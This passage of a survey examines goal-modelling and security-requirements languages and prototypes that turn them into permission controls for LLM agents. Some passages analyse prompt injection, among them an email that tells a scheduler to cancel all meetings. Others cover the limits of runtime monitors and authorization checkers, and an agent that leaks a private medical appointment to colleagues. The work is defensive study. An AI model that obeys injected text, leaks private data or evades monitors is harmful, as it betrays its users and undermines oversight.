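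STS-ml represents "any purpose" as an empty set, so it can miss conflicts between authorizations. If one authorization allows an operation and another forbids it, they conflict only if their purposes share a goal, and two empty sets share nothing. So if Dana forbids the hotel agent to read her passport number for any purpose, and a developer allows it for any purpose, this doesn't count as a conflict under the definition as printed. Her prohibition still takes precedence in the analysis of the agent's rights, but nobody finds out that the developer disagreed. An analyst can avoid this by listing the purposes explicitly.

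**Missing actors.** The default prohibition in STS-ml applies only to actors the analyst has drawn. If the hospital runs its discharge agents on another company's language model, that company may receive the text of patients' charts. An analyst who draws only the clinicians, patients and agents gets no prohibition for that company and no warning that it is missing.

It is also easy to forget the people who write the text an agent reads. Nobody planning Dana's trip would think of a hotel's web designer as an actor who can give her assistant instructions. Yu warns that the effects of dependencies can spread without any natural limit, and suggests asking who else a change would affect. For an agent that browses the web, the full answer would include too many people to draw. A single actor called "anyone whose text the assistant reads" is crude, but it makes the problem visible in the model.

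**Permission inferred from responsibility.** i* and KAOS both make it easy to assume that an agent responsible for a task may do whatever the task requires. In i*, a resource dependency gives the depender the ability to use the resource, which a reader can easily mistake for permission. KAOS assigns goals to whoever is able to achieve them. SI* separates responsibility from permission, but when the solver reports that the hotel agent has a duty and no permission, the quickest way to clear the error is to add the permission. An analyst who does this every time is again inferring permission from responsibility.

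In the 2005 SI* rules, an owner worries if an untrusted actor has received a permission. The corresponding rule in the 2007 chapter, as printed, tests instead whether the untrusted actor has received a duty, which seems to be a mistake. If Dana gave an untrusted agent permission to use her card without asking it to do anything, the later rule would imply that she has nothing to worry about.

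## Prototypes that turn goal models into controls on running agents

A goal model cannot stop an agent from making a payment until someone translates it into a form that software can execute. Few people have tried this for language-model agents. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that requirements work makes up the smallest share of research on building them. All the existing translations lose part of the model, and most need details that the diagram does not contain.

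### From SI* to business processes

Frankova, Massacci and Seguran's *From Early Requirements Analysis towards Secure Workflows* (2007) translates SI* models into Secure BPEL, their extension of a standard language for business processes built from web services. An actor becomes a partner in the process, and its main goal becomes the process itself. The parts of an AND-refinement become steps in sequence or in parallel, and an OR-refinement becomes a branch. For a delegation of execution, one partner calls a service and the other waits for the call.

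A delegation of permission becomes a request for an authorization token, which specifies the goal, the participants and whether they may pass the permission on. In the running example, a bank processing a loan application authorizes a clerk to check the customer's identity. The 2005 version of SI* dropped limits on re-delegation, so the designer has to specify by hand whether a permission may be passed on. The designer also has to choose the order of the steps in an AND-refinement.

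A solver can derive that the bank's permission reaches the clerk through a director and a manager, but a running service needs proof of this chain of delegation. Frankova and colleagues propose a broker that traces tokens back to a source the service already trusts. Dana's hotel agent would need something similar to show a hotel that its authority comes from her.

Trust does not translate well from SI* to Secure BPEL. In SI* it is one actor's belief about another, but in Secure BPEL it becomes an attestation, which is evidence that a system supplies about its own state. Dana's belief that the hotel agent won't misuse her card is different from the claim that the agent's software reports its state honestly. The mapping is also inconsistent, because the summary table and the worked example pair the two kinds of trust with opposite kinds of attestation.

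Frankova and colleagues also found a problem they call "lack of permission". It arises when A delegates a job to C through B but gives only C permission to use the data. B then has to carry messages it isn't allowed to read, so the process needs a protected type of call. Dana's assistant would be in B's position if it only relayed her passport number to the airline. A language model can only relay text that is in its context, so the assistant would have to pass on a reference to the number and let other software fill it in.

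The tool for analysing these workflows was still under development, and Frankova and colleagues don't report running any of the workflows. Other researchers built the goal model itself into the running system. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) cites Tropos4AS, an extension of Tropos in which a system monitors its own goals and adapts when it is failing to reach them.

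### A meeting scheduler with a fixed plan

The closest match to Dana's case is a workshop paper from July 2026 about scheduling meetings. *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos) starts from a model in i+, an extension of iStar 2.0. A person who wants a meeting depends on an organizer to schedule it. The organizer collects everyone's constraints by email or through a Doodle poll, then finds a time. It delegates the emails to a communication agent and the search for a time to a scheduling agent.

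i+ adds several things that a program needs: the effects of each task, its preconditions, the events that trigger it, and parameters such as which participant and which meeting. The analyst also decides what kind of agent each actor is. The organizer and the scheduling agent are "symbolic", meaning that they are ordinary programs following written rules. The communication agent is "neural", meaning that it is a language model.

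The next step is a translation into IndiGolog, a logic-based language for programming agents. Each goal becomes a procedure and a record of whether the agent has satisfied it. Each task becomes an action and a record of whether the agent has performed it. With shortened names, the top of the organizer's program looks like this:

```
proc(organize(M), [collect(M), findTime(M)]).
proc(collect(M),  ndet(byEmail(M), byDoodle(M))).
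```

Square brackets mean "do these in order", and `ndet` lets the program choose either option. When a participant replies by email, the program asks the language model to return three lists of times: when the person is available, which times they prefer, and which they could manage if necessary. A rule then turns the first list into facts:

```
causes_true(extract(P,M,Email,Free), available(P,T,M), member(T,Free)).
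```

The program records participant `P` as available for meeting `M` at every time `T` in the list `Free`. It treats the language model's answer as an outside event, like the arrival of the email, so the model never chooses the next step.

This design should limit prompt injection well. Suppose a participant's email contains an instruction to cancel everyone's meetings. The language model might be fooled, but it can only return lists of times, and no step in the program cancels meetings. The email can corrupt only its sender's own availability, which the sender could have lied about anyway. This protection holds only if the model has no tools of its own and the program fills in `P` itself instead of taking it from the model's answer.

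A correctly formatted list can still be wrong. If someone writes "any day but Tuesday" and the model returns Tuesday, the program records it as a fact, and the scheduling agent finds a solution that is valid only for the misread request. Banihashemi and colleagues list the accuracy of such readings, and whether users should check them, as open questions.

The paper presents a partial goal model and part of its translation, and a working IndiGolog interpreter is publicly available. It describes how the interpreter could search for a run that breaks a safety rule, such as one where the scheduler chooses a time before all the important participants have given their constraints. It doesn't report the result of such a search, a complete prototype or any test with real emails. The paper therefore shows that the translation is plausible, but not how well the scheduler works.

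i+ doesn't add ownership or permission. The organizer can do only what its program contains, so the plan doubles as a permission specification. For Dana this would be safe but rigid. If the airline's website asked for a visa number that nobody had included in the model, the program would get stuck, whereas an agent that chose its own steps might work out what to do. The translation also turns an AND-refinement into a fixed sequence, so whoever writes the program decides whether Dana approves the fare before or after the assistant pays. An i+ precondition on paying would make that decision visible in the model.

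### From i* models to Rust code

Developers can add other controls to an agent without fixing its plan. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yijun Yu (2026) uses i* to find where these controls belong, by looking for tasks that serve a functional goal and also affect a quality such as security. Running a shell command, for example, helps an agent to use its tools but puts security at risk. If many tasks affect the same quality, it makes sense to write the control once, as a reusable piece of code called an aspect, and attach it to all of them.

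Yu describes twelve patterns, each of which links a small i* model to an aspect written in the programming language Rust. In the Tool Scope Sandbox pattern, the quality "contain agent actions" splits into limits on files, commands and network access. The aspect has a list for each: allowed file paths, allowed commands and allowed internet domains. A programmer can then attach it to a tool with one line:

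```
#[aspect(ToolScope::new(config))]
fn run_command(cmd: &str) { ... }
```

The lists come from a configuration file, not the i* model. For Dana, the model could show that the payment tool needs a limit, but someone would still have to set it at 600 euros. The goal model helps decide where to put a check but contributes little to deciding what the check should allow. The aspect contains only paths, commands and domains, so it also loses the names of the people who granted the permission.

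The printed version of the sandbox doesn't perform the check and has only two comments describing what the code should do. A proper check would need to look beyond the first word of the command, because Yu's example passes the whole command to a shell and an attacker could add a forbidden command after a semicolon.

For a case study, Yu analysed ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 files and about 136,000 lines of Rust. He found three methods for checking file paths, so a programmer who fixes a security hole in one could leave it open in the others. Code relating to human approval appeared in 17 files, only one of which was in the module meant for approvals. These findings are a good argument for putting such checks in one place, because anyone adding a new tool could easily forget them.

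Yet none of the twelve patterns requires a person's approval. Yu matches that concern to the Action Audit Trail, which records what the agent does without waiting for approval. His recommended order also puts the audit last, so the audit aspect may never record calls that an earlier check rejects. An investigator would probably want to know about those calls most.

Yu rebuilt only one control, rate limiting, which restricts how often an agent can use a tool. He reproduced ZeroClaw's code for eight functions and replaced about 195 lines with eight one-line annotations. The new version compiled and passed its tests. This supports the claim that aspects make such code tidier, but he didn't test whether the security patterns stop an attack.

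The file counts are also rough because they come from keyword searches. When Yu checked samples by hand, 80% of the matches for security were genuine, but only 64% of those for rate limiting and 32% of those for path checks. He didn't check the matches for approval.

### A gate based on regret

Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, begin with a KAOS model of goals and obstacles. They add eight possible responses to trouble, ranging from carrying on as normal to calling a human. A gate chooses among them using an index called DRI, which is supposed to measure how much the user would regret the agent's current course. With the default settings,

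$$\mathrm{DRI} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(n)\,S}{T}\right), \qquad P(n) = 0.1\,e^{0.15n}, \qquad S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recent prompts from the agent, $L$ is the user's response time relative to what the designers expected, $R$ is how often the user refuses, and $A$ is how often the user gives up. $T$ is a "trust buffer" that starts at 1. After each action by the agent, the gate multiplies $T$ by $1 - 0.05 \times \mathrm{DRI}$.

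At 0.6 the agent must interrupt what it is doing or switch to a safe mode, and at a higher threshold it must call a human. A separate signal for surprising events can make it more cautious below 0.6.

In the worked example, an elderly person takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected 5, so $L = 3$. With $R = 0.2$ and $A = 0.1$, $S$ is 1.58. After five unanswered prompts, with the trust buffer at 0.6, the index is

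$$\mathrm{DRI} \approx \frac{0.212 \times 1.58}{0.6} \approx 0.56,$$

which is just below the threshold. But five updates can't reduce the trust buffer from 1 to 0.6, because each one removes at most 5%. If the buffer changes only after each of the five prompts, the index comes to about 0.35, which is in the lowest of the three zones. Many earlier actions would have to have worn down the user's trust already.

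A more basic problem is that the index measures annoyance. Almohammadi and colleagues define regret as a comparison with a better alternative, but their formula includes neither an alternative nor a measure of the action's harm. Suppose Dana's assistant pays 700 euros without asking her. If she normally responds on time and trusts the assistant fully, then $n = 0$, $L = 1$, $R = A = 0$ and $T = 1$, so the index is 0.05 and the gate allows the payment. The payment violates a KAOS goal such as "spend at most 600 euros", but the gate uses a score based on Dana's behaviour instead of checking that goal.

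Almohammadi and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 100 steps each. Each step had a 70% chance of friction with the user and a 20% chance of a surprise. They then switched off the surprise signal to imitate a broken sensor. The rate of "trust bankruptcy", their measure of silent failure, was 0% for the full gate and 96% for a baseline that relied only on surprise. The full gate also intervened after about 4 steps instead of 72.

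The baseline could hardly have done well, since it depended on the signal the researchers had switched off. The gate reacted quickly because it counts friction, which the simulation supplied in large amounts. The simulation had no separate event for actual harm, so it couldn't test whether a high index correlates with danger.

Some of the other results are true almost by definition. One of the five safety properties is that the index never exceeds 1, which the formula guarantees. A false alarm is defined as an escalation while the index is below its threshold, so a gate that works as specified produces none. Almohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of whether an intervention was necessary.

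The simulation is a useful test of whether the parts of the gate work together under different settings, but otherwise it tests little more than its own assumptions. With the main threshold at 0.8, two of the five properties held in only 1% of runs, and Almohammadi and colleagues warn against using that setting.

**The AgentHarm test.** Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the gate to recorded runs from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to tool-using agents. They report results for 208 scenarios and seven models. The share of requests refused rose noticeably for only two models, from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. The other five each refused at most 7% to begin with, and none changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

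For this test, Almohammadi and colleagues changed $L$ from response time to a severity weight that they set by hand for each category of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime, 6 for fraud and 4 for copyright. If nobody refuses or gives up, the formulas take the index past 0.6 at the second tool call for cybercrime, the fifth for fraud and the seventh for copyright, whatever those calls do.

The gate thus had advance information about the kind of harm involved, which a real assistant wouldn't have. It would also treat a legitimate security test as an attack. Almohammadi and colleagues report no results for harmless tasks, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

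They conclude that the gate strengthens a model's existing safety training but can't replace it. However, the difference between the models that improved and the five that didn't may come partly from how the models were tested. The researchers sent requests to those five through an ordinary chat interface and searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". The five models had no tools, so the gate had no series of tool calls to count. A reply such as "I do not have access to those tools" counted as compliance.

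The reported numbers raise further doubts. One model's refusal rate fell from 0.6% to 0%, but a gate that only adds refusals couldn't lower the rate. The benchmark has 44 harmful behaviours in four versions each, which makes 176 scenarios, not 208. The 95.5% for GPT-OSS-120B corresponds to a whole number of scenarios out of 176, but not out of 208.

In any case, the gate only judged recordings. Its effect on a running agent, which might try another route after a refusal, is unknown.

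### Starting from possible losses

A team can also write controls without drawing a goal model. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can list calendar events, change them and send emails. Its user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Nobody has attacked the agent, and each tool call is permitted on its own.

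To anticipate such problems, they adapt a safety-engineering method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The team lists everyone the agent could affect, including the other people at the meeting, and what each of them values. It then turns each value into a possible loss and looks for behaviour that could cause that loss. This resembles obstacle analysis in KAOS.

Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements and turn each into a rule that software could check:

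| Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|
| Emails about a change contain only essential details, and no private information unless the user agrees | Event details are private to people who aren't attending, and so is anything derived from them. An email may not contain data that is private from its recipient. |
| The agent promptly tells the other attendees about any change | One email to every attendee directly follows each change |

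The first rule would have prevented the leak, because the colleagues weren't attending the medical appointment. But it leaves out the word "essential", so a long private remark in the meeting's own description could still go to everyone invited. An email with the wrong time would satisfy the second rule.

The rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention the cautious option of blocking all emails once the agent has listed the calendar events. If the agent then moves a meeting, the second rule requires an email that the block forbids. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the language model before it writes the email, which would avoid the conflict.

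Both rules depend on knowing which information is private. Doshi and colleagues want to extend the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, so that every tool must come with labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. Enforcement would then be only as reliable as these labels, which a careless or dishonest tool maker could get wrong.

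They tested the idea in Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that searches every case up to a chosen size. The search quickly found ways to leak private data without the rules, but found none within its bounds once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people under the rules. Like the results of the bounded searches in Formal Tropos, this result applies to a model of the agent. The software that would intercept real tool calls is still only planned.

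### Monitoring with temporal logic

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, do have software that runs alongside an agent. It takes rules in temporal logic, much like those in KAOS. With $\Box$ for "always", the earlier refund rule without its deadline becomes

$$\Box(\mathrm{Cancelled} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathrm{RefundRequested}).$$

After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula to show what still has to happen. If the assistant cancels a hotel, the monitor adds $\Diamond\,\mathrm{RefundRequested}$ as an outstanding duty and removes it when the request goes out. If a rule can no longer be satisfied, the formula becomes "false" and the monitor reports a violation. The monitor can never report a violation of the refund rule, because a request could always come later. Restoring the 24-hour deadline would let it report a missed request.

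The monitor also needs a labeller, which decides at each step whether statements such as "Cancelled" are true. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor's verdicts are correct if the labeller never makes a mistake. They used language models as labellers and tested them in simulated environments for package delivery, cooking and science experiments.

Even small language models working as labellers for the monitor detected violations better than large ones that judged the whole log themselves. Giving the judges correct labels didn't reliably help, which suggests they had trouble with the order of events. In a separate test, the smaller models began to struggle when two relevant events were about ten steps apart. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and today's best models may be better judges.

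Labelling was 98% to 99% accurate in the science environment but only 77% to 79% accurate in the delivery one, even with the largest models. Even at 98% accuracy, a run that needs 50 labels has only about a 36% chance of containing no mistakes, assuming errors are independent. Many of Dana's rules concern tool calls, though, and ordinary code can recognise a call to the payment tool without a language model.

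Alamdari and colleagues also tried to prevent violations. Their software sampled what the agent might do over the next three steps. If a violation looked likely, the software had the agent choose again, reminded it of the rule, or replaced it with a model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without much effect on the task. Some violations remained, which would be acceptable in a cooking game but much less so if the rule protected a passport number. Where a rule concerns a single tool call, refusing the call is safer.

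The formulas don't record who granted a permission or why. Alamdari and colleagues wrote them by hand for two of the three environments and warn that vague wishes may be hard to formalise. KAOS could help because it links each formula to the goal behind it. A team could take its rules from a KAOS model and give them to a monitor like this one, although the experiments didn't include that step.

### Checking goals that the agent sets for itself

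Fixed plans are too rigid for many agents, but checking one action at a time can miss a plan that has drifted from its purpose. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an agent creates its own subgoals, and each is checked before it takes effect. The principal first approves a contract that lists required and forbidden outcomes, resource limits, outstanding duties and permitted sequences of actions. The agent must then submit evidence that each new subgoal stays within the contract, and its explanations in ordinary language give it no authority.

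In one example, an agent is fixing a failed software release. It may select unreviewed code, record a review and send users to the selected code, but users must never reach unreviewed code. A list of allowed actions would let the agent send users to the code whether or not the review has happened. The checker rejects a plan without a review as soon as the agent proposes it.

Zhu and Wang tested the checker on 48 tasks in which the plan drifted outside the contract and 48 matching ones in which it didn't. The checker prevented every forbidden outcome and let the agent finish all 48 legitimate tasks. A strong alternative that checked the whole action history missed 11 violations, which involved resources, outdated information or the way the agent combined subgoals. All the cases used a small vocabulary that the checker could fully interpret, so the results don't show what would happen if a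 tool had an effect that nobody had described.

This approach could solve a problem with both STS-ml and the meeting scheduler, because nobody would have to include the online travel agency in the model in advance. When the assistant found the agency, it would propose "book through the agency", and the checker would compare that plan with Dana's rule about her passport number. But the contract allows only one principal, so it couldn't combine Dana's permissions with her employer's. Zhu and Wang also leave open how to turn ordinary instructions into a contract. Dana, or a service she trusts, would still have to approve a formal version of her instructions.

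## Case studies in universities, banks and public administration

The security languages are meant to help people work out who should be allowed to do what, and researchers have tried them on real organisations in which people did most of the delegating. None of the cases involves a language model, but they are useful evidence on whether modelling an organisation uncovers permission problems people had missed.

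| Case | Language | Who built the model | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SET card payments | i*, then an early form of SI* | The inventors of SI* | Up to six actors per diagram | After SET's release |
| University of Trento | Early SI* | Two SI* researchers and a university IT administrator | 14 published diagrams | With the policy already in force |
| Allied Irish Bank | SI* | Two SI* researchers | About a dozen actors | After a fraud and an official inquiry |
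| Sale of building plots | STS-ml | Outside experts, then the designers of STS-ml | 10 actors | During planning |
| Weather data for pilots | STS-ml | Outside engineers, with support from the designers | 16 actors | During planning |

### The SET payment standard

In the 1990s, Visa, MasterCard and several software companies designed SET, a standard for paying by card online. Ordinary encryption protected a card number from eavesdroppers but not from a dishonest or careless merchant. Under SET, the merchant passed on encrypted card details that it could not read.

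In *Requirement Engineering meets Security*, Giorgini, Massacci and Mylopoulos (2003) wanted a model that would explain why the SET payment protocol hides the customer's card number from the merchant. SET's documentation ran to more than 1,000 pages, but it consisted of an informal business description and a programming guide, with little to connect them. Plain i* diagrams didn't help much because they showed who depended on whom for goods and payment, but not why the merchant shouldn't see the number.

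The reason became clear once the diagrams recorded that the cardholder owns the card number. The researchers then drew three versions of an online purchase. In the first, the cardholder must trust both the network provider and the merchant. Encrypting the connection removes the need to trust the network provider, and SET's design removes the need to trust the merchant. The same steps would work for Dana's passport number, with her assistant in the merchant's place.

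This is a good way to explain a design but a weak test. Massacci had already helped to verify SET formally, so the researchers knew what result the model should give. Nobody was likely to act on the result either, because Visa and MasterCard launched a successor to SET that year.

### The University of Trento

Italian law required organisations that handled personal data to write a security policy and update it every year. In *Using a Security Requirements Engineering Methodology in Practice*, Massacci, Prest and Zannone (2004) modelled their own university's policy. They took the main roles from the law. The Chancellor was the "controller", who decided why and how the university processed data. Deans, heads of department and directors were "processors", who oversaw the processing, and other staff carried it out as "operators". They refined the model down to individual offices until it matched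 the policy item by item.

They found several gaps in the official template for the policy. It showed no dependency between the Chancellor and the chief executive, who actually ran the administration. It also didn't mention how the university would get consent from the people whose data it used, even though a data-protection law required the document. In practice, the university asked for a signature on every form, which amounted to blanket consent.

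The policy also listed responsibilities without identifying who did the work. For example, the chief information officer was responsible for user accounts, but another employee created them. Without this information, nobody could check whether people had only the permissions they needed. Massacci and colleagues thought security assessments generally had this flaw. The same problem applies to agents, because a list of what an agent can access doesn't show whether it needs that access.

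Manual procedures were the hardest part to model. Offices often had routines that nobody had fully written down, since people don't need "programming" and "debugging", but an agent would need those routines in writing.

The paper reports no resulting change to the university's policy. The study mainly influenced SI*. In their July 2005 report, Giorgini and colleagues say the study taught them the lesson about untrusted delegates and monitoring that led them to refine the language.

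The 2004 paper doesn't list that among its findings. It reports that the policy contained no trust relations, because the university left them implicit in employment contracts, and that their absence made some of the formal checks impossible. The model does include an outside supplier who signs a declaration of compliance, and staff who monitor security measures. The lesson is therefore plausible, but the researchers drew it from later reflection on the case and did not measure it.

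The evidence for preferring conditions such as "only to members of the same office" over limits on depth is even weaker. It is a footnote in the 2005 report, which doesn't name the case studies it relies on.

### Allied Irish Bank

The loan-processing bank in the 2007 chapter by Massacci and colleagues is an illustration, not a named bank. The Allied Irish Bank case discussed earlier is real. John Rusnak, a currency trader at the bank's American subsidiary Allfirst, lost about $700 million and entered fake trades to hide his losses. Massacci and Zannone reconstructed the organisation from official reports.

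They modelled the Allfirst case twice, once with the roles and policies and once with Rusnak in his job. Under the policies, currency traders were not to be trusted to supply the exchange rates that other offices used or to confirm their own trades, but Rusnak did both. To avoid paying about $10,000 per office for separate data feeds, Allfirst let the offices copy the rates from his computer, and he altered the figures to get around his loss limit. He also persuaded back-office staff not to confirm some of his trades, partly because they would have had to call banks in Asia in the middle of the night.

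Rusnak inherits the distrust attached to his role, so the solver can detect that the offices both trusted and distrusted him for the same job.

A model probably wouldn't have stopped Rusnak. The bank's analysts had already called the arrangement for exchange rates "a failed procedure", but they didn't alert the managers of the offices that depended on it. A solver would only have found a flaw the analysts already knew about. The modellers could have detected the problem with confirmations only if they had known that staff were taking Rusnak's word for his trades, and those staff were unlikely to volunteer that.

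Allfirst eventually paid for separate data feeds on the advice of the official inquiry, years before the model existed. Massacci and Zannone suggested a cheaper alternative, in which the data supplier attaches a code that lets each office detect altered rates.

### Building plots and weather data

The STS-ml cases come from Paja's doctoral thesis, *STS* (2014). Paja built the tax collection model discussed earlier, consulting a representative of the main contractor, and describes the work as a self-evaluation. People outside the design team contributed more to the other two cases. They worked for partners in Aniketos, a European research project that also funded STS-ml's development.

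In the e-Government case, an urban planning department wanted an application to help people find and buy building plots. Experts from DAEM, one of the partners, drew the first model and the designers of STS-ml revised it. The automated analysis found that a map company would produce a map showing a plot's location, although the owner had never authorized the company to use that information. Modellers can easily forget that a minor supplier like this needs permission. The analysis also produced a warning because one actor was supposed to both approve the price and define the location, but no actor in the model did both.

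Paja says the problem with the map needs to be resolved before anyone builds the application, but doesn't report that the department made any changes.

The other case concerned pilots who request weather updates through a shared network. Engineers from Thales, Deep Blue and Sintef built the whole model, with the designers giving only support and feedback. The analysis reported 50 violations:

| Subject of the violation | Number | How the engineers responded |
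|---|---|---|
| Actors outside the scope of the study | 41 | Treated them as a matter of scope and assigned rights to the actors inside it |
| Missing backup routes | 2 | Dismissed them, because the network would provide backups |
| An access point that reads or copies messages in order to route them | 7 | Argued that reading is part of distributing, and that the copies only duplicate information |

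None of the 50 warnings clearly exposed a flaw in the planned system. Most resulted from STS-ml's default prohibition. This default is safe, but people who see 41 irrelevant warnings may well miss a relevant one.

The seven warnings about the access point are more relevant to agents. Paja argues that a carrier should ideally need permission only to distribute information, not to read it. A language model has to read whatever it relays, so a team that modelled an agent in STS-ml would probably get many such warnings, some of them about real leaks.

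The engineers got more value from the 17 security requirements they derived from the model. They compared these with the requirements set by SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic control. The 17 covered SESAR's requirements and included others that the engineers considered useful. None of the other four cases came as close to an independent comparison.

### How much the cases prove

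The cases show that the languages can describe real organisations in enough detail to reveal contradictions and gaps. They don't show that an analyst using SI* or STS-ml finds more problems than one using a checklist, because nobody compared the two on the same documents. A good auditor could have noticed the missing consent in Trento, and the analysts at Allfirst did notice the problem with exchange rates.

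In the SI* cases, the modellers could also change the language when it didn't fit. They added ownership after modelling SET, and split delegation in two after Trento. In their 2010 chapter, Massacci and colleagues say they revised SI* and its method in light of several industry case studies. That is a sensible way to develop a language, but a case that shaped the language can't also test it. The group went on to study a health care provider in *How to integrate legal requirements into a requirements engineering methodology* (Massacci and Zannone, 2009). More cases by the same researchers can show that the language applies to other settings, but not how well it works for anyone else.

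The weather case is the most independent of the five and had the most false alarms. One case isn't enough to tell whether this was because of the modellers, the subject or the language.

### What carries over to agents

The lesson about untrusted delegates applies here too, because Dana's employer may need a hotel agent's services before it has any reason to trust the company that runs the agent. Monitoring is also needed, and the bank case shows why monitors need an independent source of information. The offices that were supposed to check on Rusnak got their information from him, and when the back office finally insisted on confirmations, he forged them using letterheads copied from Asian banks. A monitor that relies on the assistant's own report of what it paid would have the same weakness, so it should get the amount from the payment service. Similarly, the evidence that agents submit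 to Zhu and Wang's checker has to come from a source the agents can't alter.

Conditions on who may receive a task also make sense for agents. The equivalent of "only to members of the same office" might be "only to agents run by companies that have a contract with Dana's employer". A university can check the first condition against its staff list. To meet the second, a hotel agent would need proof of who runs it, and the agent must not be able to create that proof itself.

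It would be risky to let agents operate without a limit on how many times a task can be delegated. Office workers rarely pass a task through a long chain of people, because each step takes time. Software agents could create a chain of twenty in seconds, and each step is another opportunity for a misunderstanding or an injected instruction.

The assumption of stable roles applies less well to agentic AI. Italian law fixed the main roles at the university, and updating the policy once a year was enough. An AI assistant can create new agents within a single task, so a diagram showing who fills each role quickly becomes outdated.

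In one respect, though, agents should be easier to model than people. The facts about Rusnak's actual position came from an investigation, but a program could read an agent's credentials and tool calls from configuration files and logs and compare them with the approved roles every few minutes. None of the five case studies tried this.

Legal accountability is the biggest difference between the people in these cases and AI agents. Trento relied on employment contracts, and Giorgini and colleagues note that the law required a named person to be responsible for each IT subsystem. In the loan example, the bank's director is personally liable for services that break the bank's policies, and so has good reason to check on subordinates. A hotel agent has no contract to lose, although the company behind it does. Punishment is an unreliable deterrent even for people, as the risk of up to 30 years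 in prison did not deter Rusnak.

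## Experiments on how accurately people and language models use the notations

In most of the case studies, the language's designers drew the models themselves. Someone who specifies permissions for an agent will probably have taken a short course at best, and the manager who approves the result may have had no training. Their mistakes matter more than mistakes in an ordinary goal model, because a solver derives permissions from whatever they draw.

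### How requirements experts used a goal language

In *Understandability of Goal Concepts by Requirements Engineering Experts*, Engelsman and Wieringa (2014) tested 18 people at a requirements engineering conference. Half had doctorates, and half said they could teach a requirements notation. After a 30-minute lecture, the participants had 50 minutes to model a simple case in ARMOR, a goal language for linking a company's IT to its business goals. Engelsman then compared each use of a concept with the concept's intended use.

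| Concept | Meaning in ARMOR | Users who always used it correctly | Participants who found it easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Someone with an interest in the system | 100% | 16 |
| Influence | One goal helps or hinders another | 89% | 5 |
| Goal | An end that a stakeholder wants | 88% | 6 |
| Assessment | The result of analysing a concern | 82% | 7 |
| Realization | A means achieves an end | 78% | 5 |
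| Requirement | An end that a single component must achieve | 73% | 5 |
| Driver | A key interest of a user | 71% | 6 |
| Decomposition | One intention divides into several | 19% | 4 |

Decomposition is ARMOR's name for refinement. The 19% represents three people. The measure is strict, because a participant fails it with a single wrong link. Individual decomposition scores average about 38%, which means that many participants got some of their links right.

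Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Eleven didn't find decomposition hard, but only three always used it correctly. Few found influence easy, yet nearly everyone who used it did so correctly. An employer therefore can't tell whether a permission model is correct by asking whether the analyst felt comfortable drawing it.

The main difficulty was choosing between decomposition and influence. Suppose that moving Dana's Thursday meeting would let her take a cheaper flight. Moving the meeting would help with the booking but isn't part of it. If an analyst draws it as a part, the SI* rules let the assistant move the meeting as soon as Dana gives it permission to book the flight. In STS-ml, the same mistake widens the purposes for which the assistant may use her calendar. The opposite mistake, drawing a real part as an influence, leaves the assistant without a permission it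 needs.

Engelsman and Wieringa had already run two case studies and two experiments with practising enterprise architects, who did worse. Only five concepts were used correctly by more than half of the architects. Their cases were harder and more realistic, so lack of expertise may not explain the whole difference. Decomposition scored lowest in every experiment. That consistency is the best reason to take the 19% seriously, because 18 volunteers are too few for statistical conclusions.

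The experiment doesn't provide an error rate for SI*. ARMOR took its idea of decomposition partly from i* and Tropos, but has concepts that SI* lacks, such as drivers and assessments. Engelsman and Wieringa blame the mistakes on the large number of concepts and the small differences between them. SI* has fewer kinds of goal but adds two kinds of delegation and two kinds of trust, which look at least as easy to confuse.

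### Symbols and the people who have to read them

Some critics blame the visual symbols more than the concepts. Daniel Moody and colleagues assessed i* against nine principles of notation design, known as the Physics of Notations. They judged that almost all its symbols were abstract shapes whose appearance did not suggest their meaning, and they proposed new symbols. Their assessment relied on expert opinion about what beginners would understand.

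In *Visual Notation Design 2.0* (2013), Caire, Genon and colleagues had beginners design and test symbols for i*. They asked 104 business students to draw a symbol for each of nine i* concepts, such as actor, goal and resource, and picked the most common drawing of each. Another 30 students chose the drawings they thought best. A third group of 65 then saw symbols from one set and tried to match each to the right concept.

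| Symbols | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Standard i* | 17% |
| Designed by Moody and colleagues | 39% |
| Students' favourite drawings | 42% |
| Students' most common drawings | 67% |

Random guessing would score 11%, so the standard symbols did little better than chance. The drawings students liked best were much less clear than the most common ones, so preference was again a poor predictor of performance.

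Guessing is an artificial task, so Caire and colleagues had 83 more students study one set of symbols and then identify them from memory. The error rate was 16% for standard i* and 3% for the most common drawings. A short explanation of why each symbol looked the way it did reduced the error rate for the set by Moody and colleagues to about 4%. Such explanations would take little effort to write and would improve any notation.

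All nine symbols stood for things such as actors and goals, and none stood for links such as ownership, delegation and refinement, so better symbols wouldn't have prevented the decomposition mistakes.

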